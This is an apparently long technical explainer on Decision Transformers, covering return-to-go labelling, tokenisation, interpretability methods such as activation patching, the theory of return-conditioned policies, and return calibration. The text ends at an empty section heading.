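# Interpreting Decision Transformers: how return-to-go conditioning and state tokenisation shape what the policy learns

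## How a Decision Transformer turns recorded play into a policy

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns to act from recordings of earlier play. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then observes a new state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed.

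In most reinforcement learning, the agent tries something, sees what reward results and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without interacting with the environment during training, which makes sense wherever trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous. Whoever or whatever produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, and it is often a mixture of policies. For example, *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom and Colognese, 2023) uses trajectories recorded while another agent was still learning a gridworld game, so the data include failures as well as successes.

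The usual offline methods estimate how much reward each action is likely to bring and favour the actions with high estimates. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead treated a trajectory as a sequence and trained a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) to predict the next action from whatever came before it. Copying alone would give a policy about as good as the average recording. To do more than copy, the method labels every step with the amount of reward the episode went on to collect. When the trained network acts, the user sets this label to the amount of reward they want. On Atari games, simulated control tasks and a small memory puzzle called Key-to-Door, the method matched or beat the best offline methods of 2021 that do not learn a model of the environment.

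### Labelling the recordings

The label is the return-to-go, or RTG: the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. For an episode that ends at step T,

RTG(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

In an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 2 and 1, the return-to-go at the first step is 3, the sum of all the rewards still to come. At the second step it is still 3, because 2 and 1 remain, and at the third step it is 1.

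| Step | State | Action | Reward received | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | a1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | s2 | a2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | s3 | a3 | 1 | 1 |

The training sequence is then (3, s1, a1), (3, s2, a2), (1, s3, a3). It omits the rewards, but the earlier ones can be recovered by subtracting each label from the one before it. The labels depend on future rewards, so they can be computed only after an episode ends. Chen and colleagues' released code computes them by working backwards from each episode's last step.

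Strictly speaking, s stands for an observation, the part of the situation that the model receives, though most papers call it a "state". In a gridworld seen from the agent's viewpoint, the observation may leave out much of the map.

### From tokens to an action

To predict the second action, a2, the network takes five items as input: 3, s1, a1, 3, s2. Each item becomes a token, which is an input position with its own vector. Tokenisation is the rule that turns a return, state or action into such vectors, and an item's embedding is its learned vector.

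The network embeds returns, states and actions in different ways. In the Atari code of Chen and colleagues, it multiplies a learned vector by the return, which is a single number, and adds a learned offset. It looks up each action's vector in a table with one entry per possible action. The state is a stack of four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, which the network passes through three layers of learned image filters and then a linear layer. A tanh function then maps every coordinate of all three kinds of vector into the range from −1 to 1. Gridworld models use simpler state encodings, and a badly chosen encoding can distort what the policy learns.

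The example has two return tokens with the value 3, and a timestep embedding helps distinguish them. The embedding is a learned table with one vector for each step of the episode, and the network adds each step's vector to all of that step's tokens. Language models normally give each token position its own vector instead, and the Atari code also keeps a table of these position vectors.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention stage, in which a position collects information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is causal, so a position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left. The code enforces this by setting the scores for positions to the right to minus infinity before a softmax converts scores into weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. This explains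 why each triple is ordered return, state, action. When the model predicts a2 from the position of s2, it needs the return 3, which is on the left, and it can't use a2 itself, which is on the right.

After the last layer, a linear map takes the vector at the position of s2 and produces the action. With discrete actions, it produces one score per action, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the game has three actions, with logits of 2.0 for "forward", 0.5 for "right" and 0 for "left", the probabilities are about 74, 16 and 10 per cent. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the map outputs the numbers directly. In both cases, the map uses only the vector at the state token. The return is one position to the left, so it can influence the action only through attention.

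Long episodes do not fit into the input, so the network works on a window of the last K steps, which takes 3K tokens. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of that length. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) describes a variant that removes the returns from the sequence and brings in only the latest one, just before the action prediction. This reduces the sequence to 2K tokens, so attention compares four ninths as many pairs of positions.

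### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network's weights so that its predicted actions move closer to the recorded ones. For discrete actions the measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action, averaged over the steps:

loss = −[log p(a1 | 3, s1) + log p(a2 | 3, s1, a1, 3, s2) + log p(a3 | 3, s1, a1, 3, s2, a2, 1, s3)] / 3.

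If a2 was "forward" and the network gave it a probability of 74 per cent, that step adds about 0.3 to the loss. A probability of 10 per cent would have added about 2.3. For continuous actions the loss is the mean squared error, so a predicted torque of 0.3 against a recorded 0.5 gives an error of 0.04. The causal mask prevents each state position from using the recorded action it has to predict, so the network can make all the predictions in a window in a single pass.

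Neither formula contains a reward. Returns enter only as inputs, so training pushes the network to imitate a terrible episode as closely as an excellent one, but under a different return label. This is meant to let a user request the better behaviour later, which requires the labels to separate the two kinds of behaviour well enough. How well they do depends on the data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) formally describes the ideal as a single trained network that represents a family of policies, one for each target return. Such a return-conditioned policy takes a desired return as an input and imitates the actions that accompanied it in the recordings.

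### The acting loop

At run time, the episode's rewards aren't known yet, so the user supplies a target return, such as 3. The network receives (3, s1) and produces a first action, either by sampling from the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. The environment then produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. If the first reward is 0, the remaining return is still 3, and the network now receives the earlier tokens, its first action and the pair (3, s2). If the next reward is 2, the third step starts from (1, s3). A final reward of 1 brings the remaining return to 0.

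In this case the loop has reproduced the recording's labels of 3, 3, 1, but it does not always do so. If the second reward is 0 instead of 2, the third step starts from a return-to-go of 3, even if no recorded episode ever earned 3 from such a state. If a user starts with a target of 10 and the rewards match the recording, the labels will be 10, 10, 8. The loop only subtracts rewards and does not check whether the target is attainable. Return calibration, the match between the return a user requests and the return the policy achieves over a range of targets, therefore needs to be measured for each trained model.

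Many of the gridworld games used in interpretability work give a reward only at the end of an episode. The return-to-go therefore stays constant until then, and every triple in the episode contains the same value. Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, found this redundant token awkward for analysis and gave it as one reason to consider other kinds of trajectory model.

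### Tools for looking inside

The network described so far is a chain of matrix operations with known weights, but reading the weights is not enough to understand what it does. Research on Decision Transformers repeatedly uses a handful of techniques, most of them developed on language models. The small numbers below are invented for illustration.

The residual stream is the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. At the position of s2, the stream starts as the state embedding plus the timestep embedding. The attention stage adds a vector, the MLP adds another, and the model predicts the action from the total.

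An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. A head has two separable parts. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") decides where it reads from, by giving each available token an attention score, a share of weight that sums to one over those tokens. Its OV circuit ("output" and "value") decides what it writes once it has read. In symbols, the head's output at position i is

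h(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j), summed over the positions j it can read,

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the attention score, and W_O W_V is the matrix of the OV circuit. At the position of s2, a head might put 0.8 of its weight on the return token and 0.2 on s2 itself, and its OV circuit might turn the return token's vector into a push towards "forward". A high attention score alone proves little, since the OV circuit may write something that has no bearing on the action.

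Researchers measure how strongly a network favours one action over another with the logit difference, which is one action's logit minus the other's. With the logits above, the difference between "forward" and "right" is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so "forward" is about four and a half times as probable. Single logits are harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that work against the favoured answer. However, the difference between two actions' logits leaves out any other actions. Bloom and Colognese used forward minus right in a game with three actions, and defended the choice by noting that the logits for right and left rose and fell together.

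Because the residual stream is a sum, a form of attribution can often split a logit difference into parts, one for each component that contributed. A difference of 1.5 might consist of 2.0 from the state embedding, −0.8 from one head, 0.1 from another and 0.2 from the MLP. The split is cleanest when nothing rescales the vectors or transforms them nonlinearly, so Bloom and Colognese removed the normalisation steps between their model's layers and the tanh functions from its embeddings.

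Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, to see which behaviour disappears. Removing the head that contributed −0.8 should increase the lead of "forward" to 2.3, unless the MLP also depended on that head, in which case the MLP's contribution changes too. Ablation captures this indirect effect, which simply summing the contributions misses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since a zero activation has no special meaning to the network. They also warn about backup components, which contribute little until another component fails. In one language-model study they cite, the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked less important than it was.

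Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal activation from one run of the network into another run on a different input, and measures how much of the behaviour moves with it. The standard illustration in Heimersheim and Nanda has a language model complete "The Colosseum is in" while some of its activations come from a run on "The Louvre is in"; if the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried information about the landmark. For a Decision Transformer the two runs can share all their states and differ only in the return. Suppose the logit difference is 1.5 with a return of 3 (the "clean" run) and −2.5 with a return of 0 (the "corrupted" run). Copying one head's output from the first run into the second gives 0.5. The score that Bloom uses is

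restored difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

here (0.5 + 2.5) / (1.5 + 2.5) = 0.75, so the one head restores three quarters of the effect.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If the behaviour requires two heads, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging only one does not break it. A patching result also concerns only the difference between the two chosen inputs, so an experiment that changes only the return will miss a component that detects walls in the same way at every return.

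A probe is a simple model trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. For example, one could collect the residual stream at many state tokens, label each one by whether a wall stood ahead of the agent, and train a linear classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the policy uses that information requires an intervention such as ablation or patching.

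### Why interpretability researchers chose these models

Small size is the most obvious attraction. The model that Bloom and Colognese analysed has one layer, two attention heads and three possible actions, and its input window holds a single timestep. GPT-3, the language model that Elhage and colleagues give for comparison, has 96 layers. A researcher can examine every head in a one-layer model and follow each path from input to action. The games are also small enough to list the situations that matter: a wall, an obstacle or the goal ahead.

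The other attraction is that the goal, or at least a numerical stand-in for it, is an explicit input. With most trained agents, an observer has to infer from behaviour what they learned to pursue. Here the desired return has its own token, which a researcher can change while keeping the state fixed. In the memory game that Bloom studied, the agent walks to the object that matches an instruction when the return is set to 0.90, but turns the other way and walks to the wrong object when it is set to 0. The maze is the same in both runs, so any difference inside the network must come from the return. Bloom and Colognese compare this procedure to flashing lights on and off from a distance to draw attention to the circuits involved.

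With a longer window, changing only the latest return would make the history inconsistent, because the differences between successive returns encode the rewards already received. Bloom therefore changed the return at every position at once. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* gives the general form, which adds the same amount to every return in the window. For example, 3, 3, 1 becomes 4, 4, 2, which preserves the implied rewards of 0 and 2. Even then, the new returns may never have occurred with those states in the recordings.

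AI safety is another reason to study Decision Transformers. Bloom argues that they resemble the language models people want to understand, because both are transformers that learn to predict the next item in recorded behaviour and that users then steer. Unlike ordinary text, a game also provides a task that succeeds only if many separate predictions fit together, such as fetching a key and then opening a door with it. It is much less certain how far findings will carry over to bigger systems. Bloom and Colognese chose their training settings to make the model as interpretable as possible, and they regard their success as only weak evidence that the same methods will work on more complicated Decision Transformers.

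## What a model learns when actions are labelled with returns

The loss function contains no rewards, so it isn't obvious that training on return labels should produce good behaviour. Probability theory exactly describes the policy that a network with unlimited data and capacity would learn. This description explains much of what researchers have since observed in real networks, including some behaviour that looks irrational.

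### The policy that perfect training would give

Take all the recorded steps that share a state s and a return-to-go R. If the recorded action was "forward" in 70 per cent of them and "right" in the rest, the network gets the lowest average cross-entropy loss on these steps by giving "forward" a probability of exactly 0.7. Perfect training therefore reproduces how often each action occurred among steps with the same state and the same return. By Bayes' rule, that frequency is

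π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy chose action a in state s, P(R | s, a) is the probability that the return R followed that action, and P(R | s) is the overall probability of the return R from that state. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this formula for a family of methods that includes the Decision Transformer, for which s must stand for the entire visible history. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the version for continuous returns, which replaces the probabilities of R with probability densities. Continuous actions are harder to handle, because a network trained with squared error learns only the average of the matching actions. If half of the matching recordings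 steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average action steers into the obstacle.

An action that the behaviour policy never took in some state has β(a | s) = 0, and no target return can raise its probability above zero. If a return is equally likely after every action, the fraction equals 1 and the policy simply copies the behaviour policy. The effect of the return is easiest to see in the logit difference between two actions:

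log π(a1 | s, R) − log π(a2 | s, R) = [log β(a1 | s) − log β(a2 | s)] + [log P(R | s, a1) − log P(R | s, a2)].

The first bracket reflects how the behaviour policy tends to act and does not depend on R. If the return changes while the state stays fixed, a perfectly trained network's logit difference changes only through the second bracket, which measures how strongly R indicates that the action was a1 rather than a2. The network learns which actions accompanied a return in the recordings, but its training does not require it to learn which actions would cause that return.

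### When a high return comes from luck

Suppose that an agent makes a single choice between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy chooses equally between them. In 1,000 recorded episodes there are about 500 safe choices that paid 5, 50 gambles that paid 10 and 450 gambles that paid 0. A user who wants the best possible result sets the target return to 10. Every episode that earned 10 was a gamble, so

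π(gamble | 10) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

The policy gambles every time and earns 1 on average.

| Target return | Action selected | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gamble | 1 |
| 5 | safe | 5 |
| 10 | gamble | 1 |

A network trained on the same recordings without any labels would choose each action half the time and earn 3 on average, so the label has made the policy worse. The 450 failed gambles are in the training data, but they carry the label 0, so they do not affect what the policy does when the label is 10. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) confirmed this on a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where increasing the training data from 5 per cent of the dataset to all 5 million frames did not improve a Decision Transformer.

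A lower target of 5 solves the problem in the gambling example, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case in which no target works. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy takes the better action only 10 per cent of the time. Each action therefore accounts for a reward of 1 in 9 per cent of all episodes. With a target of 1, the policy picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, when it could earn 0.9. A target of 0 gives an even worse policy, because the worse action was taken in most of the episodes that earned nothing.

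These failures come from randomness in the environment. A random behaviour policy doesn't cause them, because the network can repeat a lucky choice of action. In the Key-to-Door puzzle, an agent must pick up a key in one room to succeed at a door two rooms later. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 trajectories of random actions and reached a success rate of 94.6 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for random play. The few random walks that had found the key and the door followed a route that works every time. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, including Atari games and simulated locomotion, are deterministic or close to it, which hides the failures that environmental randomness causes.

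### Conditions for the request to come true

In a deterministic environment, return conditioning works because of a cancellation. The first step of an episode contributes the fraction P(R1 | s1, a1) / P(R1 | s1) to the probability of the policy's action sequence. Without randomness, taking a1 in s1 always gives the same reward r1 and the same next state s2. Earning R1 after a1 is then the same event as earning R1 − r1 from s2, so the top of the first fraction equals the bottom of the second. The two cancel, and so does every later pair. For any action sequence that earns R1, what remains is

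P(a1, …, aH | s1) = β(a1 | s1) · … · β(aH | sH) / P(R1 | s1),

where H is the number of steps in an episode. Every other sequence has probability zero. The policy acts like the behaviour policy would if all the episodes that missed the target had never happened.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues turn this argument into a guarantee with three conditions, for rewards between 0 and 1:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes earn exactly the target return.
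- **Near-determinism.** At every step, the probability that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value is at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
- **Consistent targets.** The target at each step equals the previous target minus the reward just received. The acting loop's subtraction ensures this.

Under these conditions,

average target − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

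With ε = 0, the policy achieves any target return that the data cover. It is optimal if the target is the best attainable return, but the user has to know what that return is. The guarantee weakens quickly once there is randomness. For episodes of 10 steps, with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. For episodes of 100 steps, the same values give a bound of 120, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 100. The bound is a worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples that come within a constant factor of it.

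If the policy only replays the episodes that hit the target, the simpler method of discarding the poor trajectories and imitating the rest should do just as well. Chen and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary imitator on the top 10 per cent of the data, ranked by episode return. On eight simulated-control datasets with plentiful data, its average score was within two points of the Decision Transformer's. On Atari, where they used only 1 per cent of the available recordings, the imitator did far worse. In Pong it scored 2.5, against 106.1 for the Decision Transformer, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. With so little data, the poor episodes apparently contain useful information about how the game works, and the return labels let a network learn from them without copying their results.

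Coverage can be a severe condition even when the environment is deterministic. In another construction by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action leads to either a good branch or a poor one. The good branch offers a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy rarely takes the action that earns it. The poor branch offers 0.5 per step, which the behaviour policy collects often. The probability of a total return k is 0.5 × 0.1^k through the good branch and 0.5 × 0.25^k through the poor one. With a target of 5, the return-conditioned policy is therefore almost 100 times as likely to choose the poor branch. In episodes of H steps, the poor branch cannot return more than H/2, so only a target above H/2 selects the good branch. Such returns occur in at most one episode in 10^(H/2), or one in ten billion when episodes last 20 steps.

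Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same difficulty in real networks on a simple navigation task. Their recordings came from a random walk in a plane, with a ring of penalties around the goal. Almost any walk that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so high returns were extremely rare. They trained a Decision Transformer and one other return-conditioned network, and neither learned to earn a positive return. When they replaced the penalties with a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal, both networks did well.

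### Why good parts of different trajectories do not join up

Many offline methods can combine the first half of one trajectory with the second half of another, which is called stitching. Return conditioning cannot do this in general. In an example modelled on one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a maze has a west entrance, an east entrance and a junction. Recorded agents from the west go to a dead end half the time. Otherwise they go to the junction, where they always turn the wrong way and earn 0. Agents from the east go to the junction, turn the right way and earn 1. An agent that starts in the west should go to the junction and copy the agents from the east.

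No recorded episode from the west earned 1, so with a target of 1 the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. With a target of 0, the policy reaches the junction half the time and then turns the wrong way, as every recorded agent with a return of 0 did there. Raising the target to 1 at the junction would make a network that receives only the current state turn the right way. But a Decision Transformer's input also shows that the agent came from the west, and no recorded agent with that history turned the right way.

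Dynamic programming methods avoid this problem. They estimate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, so a high value at the junction passes back to the west entrance even though no single episode covers the whole route. A return label cannot combine information across episodes in this way because it describes only one complete episode.

A neural network might still generalise beyond the formula. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with the kind of network studied in *RvS* ("reinforcement learning via supervised learning", 2021), a small multilayer perceptron that receives only the current state and a desired return. In the first dataset, some trajectories moved upwards from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. The small network did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed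 completely, because it recognised the start of an upward trajectory and continued it to the top of the board. The second dataset added trajectories that went right from the start, and the small network failed as well. This suggests that it had succeeded on the first dataset because the most common behaviour, not the return label, happened to take it to states where the label pointed to the goal.

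Chen and colleagues do report some stitching. They trained a network on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 nodes and used it to generate short paths, of which 15.8 per cent combined segments from different walks. Unlike in the usual acting loop, the network also predicted returns and chose a new one at every node, with a strong preference for short paths. This resembles raising the target at the junction. Using random walks probably also helped, because a walk's earlier route has no bearing on where it goes next, so the history could not mislead the network as it does in the maze.

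### Taking luck out of the label

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve what a user requests exactly when the label doesn't help predict what the environment will do next, given the earlier states and actions. In the gambling example, a gamble pays off with probability 0.1, but every gamble labelled 10 paid off. The label therefore contains information about luck, and the policy acts as if the payoff were guaranteed.

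ESPER addresses this problem by replacing each episode's return with the average return of a group of similar episodes. Grouping the example's episodes by action labels every safe choice 5 and every gamble 1, including the gambles that returned 10. A user who requests 5 then gets the safe action, and one who requests 1 gets the gamble, whose average return is 1.

In realistic problems the right groups are not known in advance, so ESPER learns them in three phases. First, a network assigns each trajectory to a group, and two other networks use that assignment: one predicts the agent's actions and the other predicts the environment's next state. Training rewards the grouping for helping the action predictor and penalises it for helping the state predictor:

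grouping loss = −w1 · log p(action | state, group) + w2 · log p(next state | history, group),

where w1 and w2 set the balance. The second term discourages groups based on luck, and the first prevents the network from putting everything into one group. In the second phase, another network learns each group's average return. In the third, a Decision Transformer trains as usual on the new labels.

On a gambling task in which the best action always pays 1, the ordinary Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while ESPER earned the full 1.0. In the simplified 2048, where creating a 128 tile pays 1, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, ESPER scored 0.81, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the values of actions, scored 0.7. ESPER reached 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes ignores one column. The size of the improvement there is uncertain because Paster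 and colleagues report the ordinary model's best score as 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text.

ESPER gives up much of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive. It needs several extra networks, including one that predicts the environment well enough to separate luck from the effect of actions, and Paster and colleagues expect it to fail where no such network can be trained. The first phase trains two networks against each other, which makes training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can group the trajectories differently. The label also becomes an estimate of average return instead of a sum that can be checked against the recording, which matters to anyone who studies the return token.

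Another option is to label actions with their advantage, which is the average return after taking an action in a state minus the average return from that state. In the gambling example the average return is 3, so the safe action has an advantage of +2 and the gamble −2. Conditioning on a positive advantage selects the safe action. The Bayes formula still applies, with "the advantage is positive" in place of R. To condition on return-to-go, an absolute amount, the user has to know which returns are attainable. Because an advantage is relative to the state, the user can ask for an action that is better than usual without knowing the best possible score.

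Advantages can also make stitching possible. In the maze, suppose that half of the visits to the junction come from each entrance. The junction is then worth 0.5 on average, and turning the correct way there has an advantage of +0.5. From the west, going to the junction is worth 0.5 and the dead end is worth 0, so going to the junction has an advantage of +0.25. An agent that takes only actions with a positive advantage completes the route. This works only if the value estimate treats the junction as the same state regardless of entrance and passes its value back one step. Advantage conditioning therefore brings back the learned value estimates, and their errors, that the Decision Transformer avoided. It also loses the range of performance levels that a return-conditioned policy is supposed to offer.

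### Requested and achieved returns

To assess return calibration, Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and plotted the average return achieved at each value. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated in every task, and in Pong and two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker, they matched almost perfectly. But high correlation alone is weak evidence of good calibration, because a policy that always earned half the target return would also have a perfect correlation.

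*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measures the gap between requested and achieved scores on nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark collection. It tests each trained network on targets from the minimum to the maximum return in steps of 100, running 30 episodes at each target. The error is the root mean square of the gap, in units where an expert scores 100. The ordinary Decision Transformer had an average error of 21.4.

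The paper's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, also trains a critic, a second network that estimates the value Q of an action. During training, the method shifts all the returns in the window by a random amount and compares the critic's estimates for the actions predicted before and after. If the estimate moves in the opposite direction to the returns, the loss includes a penalty equal to the change in the estimate. For example, if adding 100 to the returns lowers the estimate from 42 to 40, the penalty is 2, but if the estimate rises to 45, there is no penalty. The penalty enforces only the order of the values because a critic trained on fixed data often gets their sizes wrong. The critic trains alongside the policy, on actions that the policy predicts when its returns are set higher than the recorded ones. Without that increase, the critic's estimates would stay close to the behaviour policy's mediocre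 results.

| Method | Average calibration error | Total score on nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 685.4 |
| QT | 34.2 | 808.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 856.9 |

QT, an earlier method, also adds a critic to a Decision Transformer but always pushes the policy towards actions with the highest estimated value, so it scores well only when a user wants the maximum return. Benchmark scores therefore give little indication of whether a network uses its return input. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which modifies the attention layers, had a lower calibration error than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Q-ALIGN DT also adds a small convolution layer that mixes neighbouring tokens before attention. Without this layer, its average error rises to about 12.8, so most of the improvement over the ordinary model seems to come from the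 rest of the method.

The two papers disagree about HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues found an almost perfect match between target and achieved returns, using data from an agent's training up to a medium level. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* found that the ordinary Decision Transformer hardly responded to the target, and reports an error of 30.9 on the same type of data. This error doesn't show which finding is right. If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that ignores them and always scores 36.6, the Decision Transformer's benchmark score on this data, would have an error of about 32. A policy that follows its targets perfectly up to 36.6 and then levels off would have an error of about 29. Most of the error in both cases would come from targets that the policy couldn't reach, so a difference in the range of targets might explain part of the disagreement.

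In HalfCheetah the return has a fairly simple physical meaning, since the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A well-calibrated network should therefore run faster when given a higher target return, and Q-ALIGN DT did. Without further training, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* also used the return to control speed in a related task, running at a set velocity. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142, compared with −765 for the ordinary Decision Transformer and −122 for one of the methods trained on the velocity task.

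### Targets outside the data

When nobody in the recordings earned the target return from a given state, the formula is undefined, but the network still produces an action by extrapolating from its training data. In the Atari version, a tanh function limits every coordinate of the return embedding, so beyond some point a larger target hardly changes the input. The acting loop can also produce a target that nobody earned from the current state partway through an episode, when expected rewards do not arrive.

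Chen and colleagues based their conclusion that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate on Seaquest, an Atari game in which they prompted it with targets above the highest return in the dataset. Their benchmark results suggest that a high target often makes little difference. They set the targets for Seaquest and another game, Qbert, to about five times the dataset's maximum. In Seaquest, the network averaged 1,129 points when trained with return labels and 969 without them, and the ranges over three training runs overlap. In Qbert, it did slightly better without labels, scoring 2,464 points against 2,216. For HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues got better results with a target of half the expert's return than with the full return, which they attribute to the relatively low returns in the data.

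The model may also fall back on common behaviour, as the small network did in the first stitching experiment. Q-ALIGN DT is more predictable. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proves that as the target grows without limit, the method's policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value, provided that the dataset covers every possible action. Real datasets seldom do, and the quality of the result also depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

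### Return conditioning without attention

The theory applies to any kind of network, not just transformers, because the formula describes the best prediction of an action from a state and a return. *RvS* puts the Decision Transformer and many related methods into one framework and examines which design choices matter. Its return-conditioned version replaces the sum of future rewards with the average reward per remaining step, counting steps up to the maximum episode length. For the three-step episode with rewards 0, 2 and 1, and a maximum length of three, the labels are 1, 1.5 and 1 instead of 3, 3 and 1. According to Paster and colleagues, *RvS* found that a two-layer perceptron with enough regularisation (constraints that limit overfitting) can outperform transformers with a fraction of the computation. Paster and colleagues also found that a perceptron was sufficient for ESPER on their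 own tasks.

The transformer does have an advantage on some problems. When Chen and colleagues reduced the Decision Transformer's window to a single step on Atari, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout, but hardly changed in Qbert. Each state already contains four screen images, so the missing information was probably not just the movement of the ball. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history lets the network work out which of the dataset's many policies produced the actions.

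A small perceptron can follow a target return without any attention heads, so a transformer's ability to do so is not evidence of any particular attention mechanism. Where the two perform equally well, the transformer's attention may do little more than carry the return from its own token to the state token. The perceptron does not need this step because it receives the return and the state together.

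History can also make the return redundant. Suppose a dataset contains an expert who always moves forward and earns 10, and a novice who always turns right and earns 0. At the first step, the network can distinguish them only by the return label. After a few forward moves, the history also identifies the expert, so the network can predict the next action without using the return. If a researcher then changes the return to 0, the network receives an expert's history with a novice's label. This combination never occurred in training, and the loss never penalised the network for ignoring either the history or the label at this stage. The network may therefore respond strongly to the return at the start of an episode but weakly later, so an experiment that tests only one of these positions could mislead researchers about the whole policy.

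## How the return-to-go reaches the action inside the network

How strongly a network responds to its return label depends on its architecture as well as on how much the history already reveals. The return enters at one token and the action is predicted from the next, the state token, so attention has to carry the return information between them. Several papers argue that the standard design does this badly and propose replacements. These often perform better, but the explanations for the improvement are less certain than the improvement itself.

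### A single number as a vector

Without the tanh function of the Atari code, the embedding of a return R is

e(R) = R · w + b,

with a learned vector w and a learned offset b. On locomotion tasks the usual practice, which *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* also follows, is to divide returns by 1,000 first, so a return of 12,000 enters the network as 12. Changing the return from R to R′ moves the embedding by (R′ − R) · w. Every change in the return therefore lies along one direction, and a bigger change moves the embedding further.

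An attention head at the state token can respond to this change in two ways. Before the softmax, the head's score for the return token is a linear function of R, so a different return can make the state token read more or less from it. The OV circuit also acts on e(R), so the content that the head writes changes too. Leaving out timestep embeddings and normalisation, the return token adds

A(R) · (R · W_O W_V w + W_O W_V b)

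to the state token, where A(R) is the attention score. Suppose that, at full weight, the w part raises the logit difference by 1 per unit of return and the b part lowers it by 1. If the attention score is 0.5 at a return of 3 and 0.2 at a return of 0, the contributions are 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0 and 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2.

Many transformers also rescale each vector to a standard size before attention. Once R · w is much larger than b, raising R further hardly changes the rescaled vector. A very high target can then give the attention layer almost the same input as a high one, much as happens with the tanh function in the Atari code.

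A linear encoding suits a policy that shifts steadily from one behaviour to another as the return rises. In the gambling example from the previous section, the policy has to gamble at a return of 0, play safe at 5 and gamble again at 10. Its preference for playing safe must peak in the middle, and a linear function of the return can't do that, so the attention softmax or an MLP has to create the peak.

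The Multi-Game Decision Transformer of 2022, a single network that played dozens of Atari games, instead sorted returns into bins and looked up a separate learned vector for each bin. This lets the network learn an unrelated response for every bin, including a peak in the middle, but the encoding doesn't represent the order of the bins. If the bins were ten points wide, returns of 41 and 49 would get the same vector and 51 would get a different one. The network would also have no basis for extrapolating to a bin that never occurs in training. The single direction w is easier for a researcher to trace than a table of separate vectors.

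With either encoding, the latest return can affect the action only through the current state token, because earlier tokens cannot attend to the return and the current state is the only token after it when the model predicts the action. The state token can attend to the latest return in any layer. It can also pick up older returns indirectly, by attending to an earlier state or action token that attended to them in a previous layer.

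### Do returns get too little attention?

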